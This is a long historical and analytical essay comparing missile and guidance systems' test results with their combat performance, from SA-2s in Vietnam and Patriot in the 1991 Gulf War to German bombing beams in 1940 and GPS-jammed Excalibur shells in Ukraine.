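Linebacker II, in December 1972, helps to separate the effect of jamming from that of evasion. The targets were mainly B-52s, heavy bombers that flew high and, on the first nights, had orders not to manoeuvre on their bombing runs. The SA-2 was built to hit such targets, yet it took 71 missiles to bring down each aircraft. Evasion can't explain that, so jamming and clouds of chaff probably explain much of it. Defenders also fired more missiles at the B-52D than at the B-52G, yet five of the nine bombers lost in the first three missions were B-52Gs, and only half of the B-52Gs had upgraded jammers.

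The defenders had adapted as well. They fired in barrages at the point where the bombers turned for home, because banking weakened their jamming. They also guided missiles with a gun-control radar on frequencies that the Americans could not at first detect or jam. The defenders shot down six B-52s on the third mission alone.

### Patriot against Iraqi missiles in 1991

The American Patriot system began as a defence against aircraft, and the Army modified it in the late 1980s to stop short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War it defended Israel and Saudi Arabia against the Al-Hussein, an Iraqi version of the Soviet Scud. About 80 of these missiles came down in or near the two countries, and Patriot crews fired at about 44 of them. Official accounts of the results changed repeatedly:

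- During the war, General Norman Schwarzkopf spoke of 33 successes out of 33, and President George Bush of 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*.
- In March 1991 the Army's figure was 96%.
- In May 1991 it was 69%.
- In April 1992 it was 59%. The Army put the share of Scud warheads destroyed at 52%, and had high confidence in only 25%.

These dates come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists. The whole drop in the Patriot's reported success rate between March 1991 and April 1992 came from rescoring the same engagements.

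The early figures relied on bad evidence. Crews mostly ran their equipment without data recorders, apparently because they feared the recorders would cause malfunctions. The control panel showed a "probable kill" when a Patriot exploded at about the expected time and place, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the blast was likely to destroy a warhead. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported that some units had claimed to have destroyed more Scud warheads than Iraq had launched. Another Army study assumed that Patriot had destroyed any warhead that left no damage on the ground. It covered only a third of the Saudi engagements and depended on one engineer who reached the craters days or weeks later, often after someone had filled them in.

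GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence that Patriot had destroyed a Scud's warhead, such as a recovered Scud with fragment holes, in about 9% of engagements, or four Scuds. The actual success rate could have been higher, because this figure counts only well-documented successes. An analyst at the Congressional Research Service thought the Army's original data supported one warhead kill. Israel's former defence minister and its wartime chief of staff said Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

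Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, looked for better evidence in television footage. Air stops the hot gas from an exploding Patriot almost at once, so the fireball can serve as a fixed marker. At the usual height a Scud moved about 70 metres between one video frame and the next. Lewis and Postol measured the gap on screen between the fireball and the Scud, and divided it by the distance the Scud moved per frame. Call the result N. If the fireball lay on the Scud's path, the camera's angle shortened both distances equally, so

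miss distance ≥ (N − 1) × 70 metres

where the subtracted 1 allows for the Patriot exploding at any moment between two frames. If the fireball was well off the path, the Patriot had missed anyway. They called a shot a clear miss when N was about three or more, which means at least 140 metres. A Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of a warhead to destroy it.

When the fireball covered the Scud, they judged the result by what happened next. If a bright object carried on to the ground and ended in a large flash, they took it to be a live warhead. They eventually scored 29 engagements and found 28 failures, one unclear case and no destroyed warheads.

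Critics said the footage could not support this. GAO reported experts' objections that the frame rate was too slow, that a single camera cannot establish a miss distance, and that a real Patriot fireball is about 10 metres across, not 100. The physicist Peter Zimmerman told Congress that a successful interception would nearly always look like a late explosion behind the Scud. He also thought the flashes on the ground might come from burning fuel or the impact. Charles Zraket, a former president of the MITRE Corporation, pointed to the lack of catastrophic damage in populated areas.

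Sullivan and colleagues found most of the objections weak. Slow film can show a miss of hundreds of metres, even though it cannot measure a near miss, and a Scud close enough to be destroyed would have stayed inside the fireball for several frames. The fireballs look too large on video, for reasons nobody has settled, but the method does not depend on their true size. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) weakens Zraket's argument by reporting that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged were also duds, and that many of the supposed kills came down in desert, sea or thinly populated areas.

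The video analysis also has gaps. Some of its failure scores assume that no other Patriot hit the Scud off camera, and the panel disagreed with Lewis and Postol about why the falling warheads glowed brightly enough to film. But if Lewis and Postol's scores are right, the Army's 59% is too high, because Patriot's success rate could not have been much above 40% even if it had stopped every Scud they did not score.

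If Patriot did fail this badly, it was largely because Iraq had accidentally made the Scud harder to intercept. To double its range, Iraq had cut the warhead to about 300 kilograms and lengthened the fuel tanks. The modified missile flew faster than those Patriot was designed to stop, and it was less stable. It usually broke up on the way down, leaving the warhead at the front of a stream of debris that acted as decoys. Some of the missiles also seem to have followed a corkscrew path, which worked as an evasive manoeuvre. The House committee found that crews fired at least 45% of their 158 Patriots at debris or false targets. The Israeli analyst Reuven Pedatzur told the committee that Israel's wartime study had blamed Patriot's inability to tell warheads from debris, and a fuse that did not work well at such high closing speeds.

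Nobody in Iraq seems to have intended any of this as a countermeasure, but it had the same effect on Patriot as one. An opponent can therefore defeat a weapon without knowing how it works, by using something its designers did not expect. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot could not engage the Al-Hussein at all. The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, changed the software in less than a week.

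Patriot also had faults unrelated to Iraqi missiles. At Dhahran, a battery failed to track the Scud that destroyed an American barracks. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced this to a software error that grew the longer the computer ran. After more than 100 hours, the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky.

### The Sparrow and Sidewinder in 1991

In the same war, according to CSBA, 51% of American Sparrow air-to-air missiles and 67% of Sidewinders succeeded, compared with less than a fifth of each in Vietnam.

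The Sparrow now had more reliable solid-state electronics and was better at distinguishing low-flying aircraft from ground reflections, and the latest Sidewinder could lock onto a jet from the front. Many crews had trained in exercises such as Red Flag. AWACS radar aircraft told crews where Iraqi fighters were and helped identify them, so crews could use the Sparrow at long range more often. The opposition was also weaker, as many Iraqi pilots were trying to escape and few fought back effectively. No stage-by-stage record like the Ault Report's shows how much each of these differences between the two wars contributed, so we can't assume the new Sparrow would have achieved 51% against North Vietnam's pilots.

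### What the percentages count

The table compares these results with those of two other Soviet surface-to-air missiles, the shoulder-fired SA-7 and the vehicle-mounted SA-6. It also includes Patriot's results from the 2003 Iraq war, when the Army again claimed a perfect record. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes a critic who found that the Army's own report listed nine interceptions among 23 Iraqi launches. A dash means there is no test result or claim to compare with the combat figure.

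| Missile | Test result or claim | Combat result | What the combat figure counts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, 1965–68 | 71% | 8% (27 of 340) | hits per missile fired | CSBA's combat count is fairly good; the test figure is second-hand |
| Sidewinder, 1965–68 | 65% | 16% (29 of 187) | hits per missile fired | as above |
| Sparrow, 1991 | — | 51% | successes per missile fired | fair, but a short war |
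| Sidewinder, 1991 | — | 67% | successes per missile fired | fair, but a short war |
| SA-2, 1965 and 1968 | — | 5.6%, then 0.9% | aircraft destroyed per missile fired | Werrell: good on American losses, weaker on launches |
| SA-7, Vietnam, 1972 | — | 7% (26 of 351) | aircraft destroyed per missile fired | Werrell: as above |
| SA-6, 1973 | 97% (Soviet promise) | lower, no firm rate | — | weak |
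| Shrike, 1966 and early 1967 | — | 28%, then 18% | kills per missile fired | weak; a silent radar may only be switched off |
| Patriot, 1991 | 96% (first Army claim after the war) | 59% (Army); 9% with strong evidence (GAO); none in 29 (Lewis and Postol) | Scuds stopped per engagement | disputed |
| Patriot, 2003 | 100% (Army) | 39% (9 of 23) | reported interceptions per Iraqi launch | weak; second-hand and includes launches that needed no interception |

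Missiles of more than one kind, and from more than one country, have clearly done worse in combat than in tests. It is harder to judge how common this is among missiles in general, because historians and auditors write most about the ones that disappointed.

Differences in counting explain some of these gaps much better than others. They cannot explain the Sparrow's drop from 71% to 8%, because both figures are rates per missile. They probably don't explain the SA-2's decline either, unless American crews became several times better at noticing launches. For Patriot, the way results were scored explains nearly everything known about the gap.

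Even when the number of targets stopped is undisputed, the success rate depends on whether it is calculated per target or per missile fired. Suppose the Army was right that Patriot stopped 59% of the 44 Scuds it engaged, or 26 of them. Crews fired 158 missiles, so the rate per missile was 16%, or 30% excluding the 45% of missiles fired at debris or false targets. Davis reported that Patriot's deputy project manager considered the number of missiles fired irrelevant to effectiveness, and GAO disagreed. The rate per Scud matters most to a city under attack, but an officer deciding how many interceptors to buy needs the rate per missile.

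Firing salvos widens the difference between test and combat results. If each missile independently has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n missiles fired at a target succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Two missiles that each work 31% of the time would therefore stop 52% of targets. But independence is an optimistic assumption. When a radar is following a falling fuel tank, the second missile will probably miss for the same reason as the first.

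An interception rate can depend as much on which launches are counted as on the number of hits. The Army's perfect record in 2003 fits with nine interceptions only if the other 14 launches are excluded. Excluding missiles that threatened nothing is fair, since no crew should waste an interceptor on them. But if the count also excludes missiles that a battery should have engaged and didn't, the rate overstates the battery's performance. Ukraine's interception rates in 2025 cover all incoming missiles, including any that threatened nothing, so they can understate performance.

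Misses are also harder to count than hits. American crews knew how many aircraft they had lost, but they could count only the SA-2s that somebody saw. They reported more than 9,000 launches over the whole war, though several pilots may have reported the same missile. Wikipedia's *List of US aircraft losses to missiles during the Vietnam War*, a weak source, gives North Vietnam's figure as 5,800. North Vietnam also claimed 1,046 aircraft, about one for every six missiles, while the United States confirms 205 losses. Since each side knew its own numbers best, we can combine North Vietnam's launches with American losses, which gives about 28 missiles per aircraft, compared with more than 40 using the American figures alone.

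People with a stake in a weapon often judge how well it performed. Officials from the Patriot programme and related Army offices assessed Patriot with help from Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for its analysis. They also knew the system best, so excluding them would have meant losing expertise. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about other weapons in the war, including the Tomahawk cruise missile, were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

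In Vietnam in 1972, it took an average of 1.8 SA-7s to bring down a helicopter, 10 for a slow aeroplane and 135 for a Phantom. The difference is real, since a fast jet could outrun the missile, but the last figure is unreliable because it is based on the loss of a single Phantom. The overall rate of 7% depends on the mix of aircraft flown, and would have been far higher if the Americans had sent only helicopters.

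Some missiles do their job without hitting anything. A Shrike that makes an operator switch off a radar counts as a miss, although it may have saved the aircraft that the radar was guiding a missile toward. The SA-2 had a similar effect on a larger scale. It accounted for about a fifth of the aircraft lost over North Vietnam, but it also drove pilots down to heights where guns could reach them, and guns caused 72% of the losses. From April to October 1972, only 2,346 of the Air Force's 9,315 sorties over the North attacked a target, and the rest supported those attacks.

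## Jamming the German bombing beams in 1940 and 1941

In the autumn of 1940, the British used radio transmitters to try to drown out the beams that guided German bombers to their targets at night. German airmen later said they could usually still hear the beams, but most had stopped flying along them over England. Historians disagree about how much the jamming achieved, and its effect differed among the three German systems, Knickebein, X-Gerät and Y-Gerät.

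### How the beams guided a bomber

Knickebein ("crooked leg") grew out of a radio aid that the Lorenz company developed in the early 1930s to help airliners land in bad weather. A transmitter sent out two narrow beams that overlapped slightly. One carried Morse dots and the other Morse dashes, timed so that each filled the gaps in the other. A pilot in the overlap heard a steady note. If he drifted to one side he heard dots, and if he drifted to the other he heard dashes, so he knew which way to turn. A second transmitter, far from the first, sent another beam across the target, and the crew dropped their bombs when they reached this second beam.

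The historian Alfred Price, a former RAF electronics officer, describes Knickebein in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). It transmitted 500 watts on 30, 31.5 or 33.3 MHz, from an aerial 315 feet wide that turned on a circular railway track. An aircraft at 20,000 feet could receive it up to 250 miles away. The lane of steady signal was 0.3 degrees wide, which works out at about half a mile at a distance of 100 miles and 1.3 miles at 250. An RAF crew that flew through the beam over eastern England found it less than half a mile wide. *The Blitz*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, puts the system's accuracy at roughly a square mile, enough to hit a city but not a particular factory. Any German bomber could use Knickebein with the receiver it already carried for landing.

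X-Gerät ("X-device") worked at 66 to 75 MHz and was more accurate, but it needed special equipment and training, which only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, had. The bomber followed one beam toward the target and crossed three others on the way. The first was a warning. A crew member started a clock at the second and pressed a button at the third. If the bomber took time t to fly the distance a between the second and third beams, it would cover the remaining distance b to the release point in b × t/a. With beams ten miles apart, a three-minute crossing and three miles to go, that is 54 seconds. The device then released the bombs automatically. Because it used the measured crossing time, the crew didn't need to know how much a headwind or tailwind had changed their speed.

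German orders gave the directions of these beams to within five seconds of arc, which Price converts to less than 13 feet at 100 miles. British intelligence concluded that X-Gerät could place a bomber within 20 yards over London, according to HistoryNet. These figures describe how precisely the Germans could aim a beam, but the bombs landed much less accurately.

Y-Gerät used one beam and measured how far along it the bomber had flown. A ground station sent a signal, equipment in the aircraft sent it back, and the station worked out the distance from the delay:

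distance = c × (T − d) / 2

where c is the speed of light, T is the time between sending the signal and receiving the reply, and d is the known delay inside the aircraft's equipment. At the right distance, a controller on the ground ordered the crew to drop their bombs. An error of one microsecond in T moved the bomber's apparent position by about 490 feet.

### Prisoners, wreckage and early test signals

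The British learned of the beams mainly through R. V. Jones, a physicist in his twenties who worked alone on scientific intelligence. Microphones hidden in prisoners' cells picked up one captured airman speaking of an "X-Device" for bombing unseen targets. Another carried a scrap of paper giving a bearing for a "Radio Beacon Knickebein". An ordinary beacon transmits in all directions and has no bearing, so Jones suspected a beam. According to a message decrypted in June 1940, the Knickebein at Cleves, near the Dutch border, was "confirmed" at a position in central England. Jones then asked the engineer who had examined a captured Heinkel bomber whether its landing receiver was unusual, and the engineer said it was far more sensitive than landing required.

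An authority on radio waves objected that such a short wave could not follow the earth's curve as far as England. His objection nearly got a search flight cancelled, according to a lecture Jones gave in 1947, reprinted in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*. Churchill ordered the search to continue, and on 21 June an RAF aircraft found the beam, which passed over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines. German tests had already shown that the signal carried about 30% farther than theory predicted.

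The aircraft had found a test signal. The Germans did not use Knickebein seriously until late August, so their tests gave the British two months to build jammers and listening posts. Jones later counted the tests among the Luftwaffe's mistakes. He told the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1987) that without the transmissions he might have had little evidence to work from, since no British agent had reported the enormous aerials.

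Early use also exposed the other two systems. In August, Kampfgruppe 100 began flying small raids on British factories with X-Gerät, and by the end of the month British listeners had picked up signals on a wavelength new to them. The Germans first tried Y-Gerät in action in October, months before they relied on it to lead other bombers. Some of this exposure was hard to avoid, because the Germans needed to check that the beams worked over England and give their crews practice.

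### Jamming and the story of the bent beams

The first British jammers were modified hospital diathermy sets, which heat tissue with radio waves. They transmitted about 150 watts. Aspirin, a purpose-built 500-watt jammer, followed. It sent Morse dashes on Knickebein's frequencies, out of step with the German signal. A pilot on the dash side heard dashes and turned toward the centre as usual, but still heard dashes when he reached it. If he kept turning, he came to the dot side, where he heard dots and dashes together that didn't merge into a steady note.

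When Jones briefed Churchill in June, he suggested false beams as well as jamming, according to the US National Security Agency. To bend a beam, the British would have had to send dots exactly in step with the German dots. The extra dots would have shifted the steady note, heard where dots and dashes balanced, toward the dash side.

A popular story says that the British bent the German beams. *The Blitz* describes a plan to receive the German signals and retransmit them, which would have widened the beam until it was no longer accurate. It says that people called this "bending the beam", although widening a beam does not move it. Another plan was to add a false crossing beam short of the target. Price says that nobody deliberately bent the beams, though British dashes and German dots may occasionally have combined to bend one by accident. Hackaday's *Beeping the enemy into submission* (2018)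 mentions a BBC interview in which the man in charge said that his team could have added false dots but never did. HistoryNet thinks bending was beyond British technicians at the time. These accounts disagree about whether the British could have bent the beams, but the better evidence suggests that they didn't.

German bomber crews used ordinary navigation beacons to fix their position. British stations picked up a beacon's signal and retransmitted it from somewhere else, so the crews calculated the wrong bearing.

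Jones said that the jamming disrupted Knickebein enough that many bombs meant for London fell in open country. Price doubts this. German crewmen told him they could usually hear the beam through the jamming, and he points out that the jammers spread their power in all directions while the German aerial concentrated its power in a beam. This comparison leaves out distance, which favoured a jammer ten miles from the bomber over a transmitter 250 miles away. But *The Blitz*, which rates the jamming much more highly than Price does, also reports that prisoners said experienced crews could disregard it.

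Both accounts agree that the crews lost trust in the system. The jamming proved that the British knew where the beams were, and crews feared that night fighters would be waiting along them. The RAF sent a few fighters to hunt along the beams, but they shot nothing down. Knickebein had satisfied the Luftwaffe in its trials and fell out of use because of British action, so it counts as a weapon defeated by countermeasures, even if the jamming itself was weak. London was too big a target for crews to need much guidance, and by mid-November more than 13,000 tons of high explosive had fallen on the city.

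### The wrong tone at Coventry

In the autumn the Luftwaffe assigned Kampfgruppe 100 to find targets with X-Gerät and mark them with incendiaries for the rest of the bombers. The British built a jammer called Bromide, which sent dashes at about 100 watts, and had a few in service by mid-November.

The British also expected a large raid. On 11 November a prisoner told his room-mate that Coventry and Birmingham would be attacked at the full moon, according to The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water”*. At 3 a.m. on the 14th, commanders issued orders for a counter-plan that called for as much interference as possible with German beams and beacons.

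That night Kampfgruppe 100 led 449 bombers to Coventry, and its aircraft passed within a few miles of two Bromides. The jammers were probably on the right radio frequency, but they sent dashes with an audio tone of 1,500 Hz, which Knickebein used, instead of X-Gerät's 2,000 Hz. Filters in the German receivers therefore removed the jamming. According to the CIA's notes to Jones's lecture, the mistake came from a faulty measurement of the intercepted signal. The British discovered the mistake when they examined the radio equipment of a Kampfgruppe 100 bomber that had come down in England. HistoryNet reports that the false beacon signals had confused its crew, who landed on an English beach thinking it was in France.

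The raid on Coventry killed 554 people and seriously wounded 865, according to the chapter *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications* in Basil Collier's official history of Britain's air defence. A jammer with the right tone would probably have made little difference. Collier thinks the bombers scarcely needed the beams, because bright moonlight showed them the city. Men who flew in the later waves told Price much the same. Coventry also had weak gun defences and many old timbered buildings. German units had orders to bomb particular factories in Coventry, which is evidence against the story that a pathfinder misled by British countermeasures marked the city in mistake for London.

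### Whether the corrected jammers worked

The British corrected the jammers' tone, and no later raid did such concentrated damage to a city. British intelligence concluded that the new jamming had worked, and Jones dated the defeat of X-Gerät to January 1941. But if moonlight and timber buildings explain most of the damage at Coventry, the milder results of later raids are weak evidence that the jamming worked.

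Price accepted the British view until he met Kampfgruppe 100 veterans at a reunion. About half a dozen former radio operators remembered various kinds of interference but not the British dashes. Hubert Langerfeld, the officer who had set up the beams, explained that the Germans had expected jamming. They turned on false beams early for the British to find and jam, and usually turned on the real ones only a few minutes before the first bombers arrived. Price then went through the unit's raid reports and found only four cases of effective jamming, one in December 1940, one in March 1941 and two in May. The reports are stronger evidence than memories several decades old, but they may miss some jamming, since a crew that couldn't find a beam would not always have known why. In a raid on Coventry in April 1941, for instance, five of the unit's 12 crews failed to find the beams.

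Bombers using X-Gerät could also miss their target without British countermeasures. On 29 December 1940 the Germans laid the system's main beams across central London, then moved at least one about five-eighths of a mile west, presumably to allow for wind. Most of the incendiaries fell east of the corrected line, largely within a circle two and a half miles wide around St Paul's Cathedral. The wind that night blew from the west and south-west, at 50 miles an hour or more at 6,000 feet. Kampfgruppe 100 had only ten aircraft on the raid, and its light incendiaries drifted badly as they fell.

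The best example of diverted bombs comes from the night of 8 May 1941, when the Luftwaffe sent two forces against Derby and Nottingham. Kampfgruppe 100 was to lead the attack on Derby, but none of its crews could pick up the beams. Some of the Derby bombers apparently attacked Nottingham instead, and the rest dropped their bombs on moorland. The British had also lit a decoy fire outside Nottingham. Many crews in the Nottingham force seem to have mistaken it for Derby burning and corrected their course eastward, and 230 high-explosive bombs landed in the Vale of Belvoir, killing two cows and two chickens. German communiqués announced great success at both cities. Because the British used both jamming and decoys that night, nobody can say how many bombs each diverted.

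Jones gave the only direct figures for lost accuracy, and they come from a year later. He said that during the "Baedeker" raids of 1942, the share of German bombs on target fell from about 50% to 13% after the British began jamming the X-beams with a tone too high to hear. The British had prepared this jamming in advance but failed to use it for the first two weeks. However, Jones was judging his own side's work, and targets, weather and other defences may also have changed between the two periods.

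Night bombers missed very often even without jamming, so any estimate of the bombs wasted because of it must also allow for those that would have missed anyway. A mid-1941 study of British crews who claimed to have reached their targets found that only a third had dropped their bombs within five miles of them. *The Blitz* ascribes the wide scatter of German bombs "in great part to our defences", which probably gives the defences too much credit.

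### Y-Gerät's returned signal

Y-Gerät was the most sophisticated of the three systems and the easiest to interfere with. Bombers using Knickebein or X-Gerät only received signals, but a bomber using Y-Gerät also had to transmit a reply, which the Germans used to calculate its distance. British stations could receive this reply too. If they retransmitted it, the copy mixed with the genuine signal and changed the delay that the Germans measured, so the controller would have the wrong distance and order the crew to bomb in the wrong place.

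The British were also unusually well prepared. In November 1939 an anonymous German had sent the British embassy in Oslo a report describing this way of measuring distance, and Jones had guessed that Y-Gerät would use it. Y-Gerät happened to work on the same frequency as the BBC's television service, which had closed at the start of the war, leaving a powerful transmitter unused. Robert Cockburn, who led the team that built the jammers, took over the transmitter. According to the usual account, he began at low power so that the Germans would blame their own equipment for the errors, then increased the power over the following nights.

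Jones said that the Germans found Y-Gerät jammed on the first night they relied on it to lead a raid, and *The Blitz* gives the same account. But Collier wrote that technical difficulties hindered the British countermeasures in February and March 1941, when small numbers of bombers used Y-Gerät to attack individual factories. The usual result was still a "spectacular 'near-miss'" that left the factory untouched. Y-Gerät may therefore have been too inaccurate for such small targets even with little interference. By the end of April, the unit trained to use it had lost confidence in it.

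### Why an outside signal is a weakness

The German beams had to reach England to guide bombers there, so the British could receive them too. Weapons that rely on satellite guidance have the same problem. If a weapon needs an outside signal, the enemy can attack the signal without touching the weapon.

The British could exploit the beams as well as jam them. The Germans often set up X-Gerät's beams hours before a raid, so the Air Ministry could work out where they crossed and warn the target. Bombers could also follow a beam back to its transmitter. The plan for the night of the Coventry raid included sending bombers along the beams to the stations near Cherbourg, where the crews would know to release their bombs when they reached the silent zone directly above a station.

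A weapon that relies on an outside signal can still be useful, and if Price is right, X-Gerät escaped serious jamming on most nights. The Germans switched on the real beams at the last moment, which gave the British less time to jam them. But this also left less time for final corrections to the beams, and *The Blitz* says that the system became less efficient as a result.

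## Jamming GPS-guided weapons in Ukraine

A GPS-guided weapon relies on satellites about 20,200 km away, whose signals arrive so weak that a jammer on a truck can drown them out. In 2014, the American Excalibur artillery shell met its accuracy requirement in a test that included GPS jamming. In Ukraine, the share of Excalibur shells with a confirmed hit fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August. GPS-guided bombs and rockets mostly held up better.

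### Finding a target by satellite

Each GPS satellite continually broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect, but a clock error of one microsecond makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore needs a fourth satellite to solve for the clock error as well as its three coordinates.

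Before firing, the crew loads the target's coordinates into the weapon. In flight, a computer compares the weapon's position with those coordinates and moves small fins to steer toward them. Excalibur, a 155 mm shell that glides to its target, works this way. So does the JDAM (Joint Direct Attack Munition), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. Neither normally has a sensor to detect the target, so both will miss if the coordinates are wrong or the target has moved.

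A GPS signal reaches the ground at about −127 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, according to *Jamming JDAM*, a paper by the electronic warfare specialist Thomas Withington of the London think tank RUSI. The signal is weaker than the electronic noise in the receiver itself, but the receiver can still detect it by searching the noise for the known pattern that each satellite transmits.

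Russia's R-330Zh Zhitel jammer reportedly transmits 10 kilowatts, or +70 dBm. Over 30 km its signal loses up to 126 decibels, which leaves

70 − 126 = −56 dBm

This is 71 decibels above the satellite's signal, or more than ten million times stronger. The calculation is a best case for the jammer, since it assumes a clear line of sight and puts all the power on the frequencies the receiver uses. A hill can block the jamming completely, but shells and bombs spend most of their flight too high for hills to shield them.

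Military receivers accept only encrypted GPS signals, which are hard to forge, but noise can still cover the real signal. One expert told Withington that an enemy might also receive the encrypted signal and retransmit a stronger, altered version, much as British stations retransmitted German beacon signals.

Some receivers can detect the direction of jamming and block all signals from it. They can keep navigating as long as they still receive signals from four satellites. Several jammers in different places are harder to counter, because the number of directions an antenna can block is limited by its number of elements. A shell has less room for those elements than a large bomb.

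### What happens when the signal disappears

A weapon that loses GPS doesn't usually fall out of the sky. It continues on inertial navigation alone. If the sensor that measures acceleration has a constant error, or bias, the error in position grows with the square of the time:

error = ½ × bias × time²

With an accelerometer bias of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, a weapon that loses GPS for its last 20 seconds drifts 2 metres. The drift grows with the square of the time without GPS, so a weapon that loses it for 100 seconds drifts 50 metres. An accelerometer with a tenth of the bias would reduce the longer drift to 5 metres, but the instruments in an artillery shell also have to survive being fired from a gun, which rules out many of the most accurate ones. These figures leave out errors in measuring rotation and any error in position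 or speed when GPS was lost.

Better resistance to jamming shortens the time a weapon flies without GPS. Suppose a weapon flies at 300 metres per second toward a target with a jammer beside it. If the jammer blocks GPS within 30 km, the weapon flies the last 100 seconds without GPS and drifts 50 metres. Dana Goward of the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation says in The Economist's *Electronic warfare* (2023) that M-code, a newer encrypted military signal, is about eight times harder to jam. If that means the jammer needs eight times the power, its range against M-code falls by a factor of √8, to 10.6 km. The weapon then flies without GPS for 35 seconds and drifts about 6 metres.

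Goward nevertheless expects M-code to bring only a "marginal" benefit, because GPS signals are inherently weak. That seems too pessimistic for a single jammer at the target, where M-code cuts the miss distance by a factor of eight, but it is more plausible when there are jammers along the weapon's whole route.

Whether a miss matters depends on the warhead and the target. Withington gives the JDAM's accuracy as 5 metres with GPS and 30 metres with inertial navigation alone. A 500-pound bomb may still do damage from 30 metres away. Excalibur, however, carries only a few kilograms of explosive, and its users chose it for small targets such as single guns and vehicles.

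### Excalibur's jamming tests

The Army tested Excalibur against jamming at least twice. Between April and July 2009, it fired 28 shells of an earlier version, Increment Ia-2, at ranges from 9 to 35 km, with GPS jamming present for 26 of them. The average miss was under 10 metres, but only 21 of the shells worked properly, according to *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles*, by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E.

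Increment 1b, a cheaper and more reliable version of the Excalibur shell, had its operational test at Yuma, Arizona, in January and February 2014. Inside Defense's *Excalibur Wraps IOT&E And Exceeds Accuracy Requirements* reports that ordinary artillerymen from Fort Riley fired the shells, following a tactical scenario. The median miss was 2.0 metres against a requirement of 10, and reliability was 97% against a required 90%. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* concluded that the shell achieved the required accuracy "irrespective of the presence or absence of GPS jamming".

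That conclusion is hard to apply to Ukraine, because DOT&E's summary does not give the number of shells fired under jamming, their median miss, or the strength and position of the jammers. The 2.0-metre median covers all the shells together, and a quarter of them could land a hundred metres away without changing it much. The only other miss distance in the summary, 3.7 metres at a range of 32 km, is for shells fired without jamming. DOT&E describes Excalibur as accurate to less than 10 metres "in an unjammed environment".

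The test also took place before much of the evidence about Russian jamming existed. The Economist reports that Russia had invested heavily in new electronic warfare vehicles at about that time, then used many of them in Ukraine in 2014 and Syria in 2015. By 2023 it had one large electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, according to RUSI research cited in The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*. If half of those could jam GPS at 30 km, a shell near the front would be within range of about three at once. The Army could have learned little about those conditions from even an honest test with one jammer or several weak ones.

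### Excalibur's record in 2023

Ukraine began receiving Excalibur shells in March 2022, and its gunners were delighted with them. About a year later, the shells began to miss. The Economist describes weeks in which Ukrainian gunners recorded no hits.

The fullest figures come from confidential Ukrainian reports on nearly 3,000 shells fired from American M777 howitzers around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. The share with a confirmed hit fell from a high of 55% to 7% in July and 6% in August, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, which summarizes a New York Times article. The Washington Post, which also obtained Ukrainian assessments, reported in May 2024 that the hit rate fell from more than 50% in early 2023 to less than 10% some months later.

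These rates, measured per shell fired, declined much more slowly than in the six-week collapse Patt described to Congress. Patt credits his examples from Ukraine to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI. The six weeks cannot have begun with Excalibur's first use in Ukraine, because the shell worked well there for about a year. Accuracy might have collapsed in six weeks on one part of the front after jammers arrived, while the average across three areas took months to fall. The Ukrainian reports are better evidence of the overall decline because they cover a known period and a large number of shells.

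The size of the drop in the hit rate is uncertain. Online.UA reports that the cost of a successful hit rose from $300,000 in January to $1.9 million in August, or about sixfold. If the price per shell stayed constant, a drop in the hit rate from 55% to 6% should have raised that cost ninefold. One of these figures must be rough, and the real drop may have been closer to sixfold.

### How fair the comparison is

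Ukraine may have received more than one version of the shell, but most were probably Increment 1b, the version that passed the 2014 test. The US Army bought about 10,200 Excaliburs from 2017 to 2022, according to HigherGov's *Proj 155mm Extended Range M982*, and U.S. Army's *Proj 155mm Extended Range M982* (2018) identifies the purchases planned for 2019 as Increment 1b. Any older shells would help explain the initial 55% hit rate, since the Ia-2 shells of 2009 were much less reliable. They would not explain the later decline unless crews had used up the newer shells first. The Ia-2 had also met its accuracy target under jamming, so the comparison between test and war does not depend entirely on the version.

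The hit rates rest on what Ukrainian observers saw. According to The Washington Post, the assessment warned that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and that nobody observed many of the impacts, which left the precise success rate unclear. If unobserved shells counted as misses, the confirmed rate would fall even with no change in accuracy:

confirmed hit rate = true hit rate × share of hits observed

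Jamming may well have reduced both the true hit rate and the share of hits that anyone saw. Gunners rely on drones to see where shells land, and Ukraine was losing as many as 10,000 drones a month in 2023. One Ukrainian officer estimated that about half of those losses were due to electronic attack. But reduced observation alone could explain the drop from 55% to 6% only if the share of hits seen fell to about a ninth of its earlier level. If that share halved, the true rate in August was 12%, which is still very poor.

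Small numbers are not a sufficient explanation either. One of the people quoted in the New York Times article recalled a time when only one shell in 19 hit. A 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 0.1% to 26%, so it cannot distinguish a hit rate of 6% from one of 20%. With a true rate of 55%, however, a result that bad would occur by chance fewer than once in 100,000 tries. (People do remember the worst batches, which makes this weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.)

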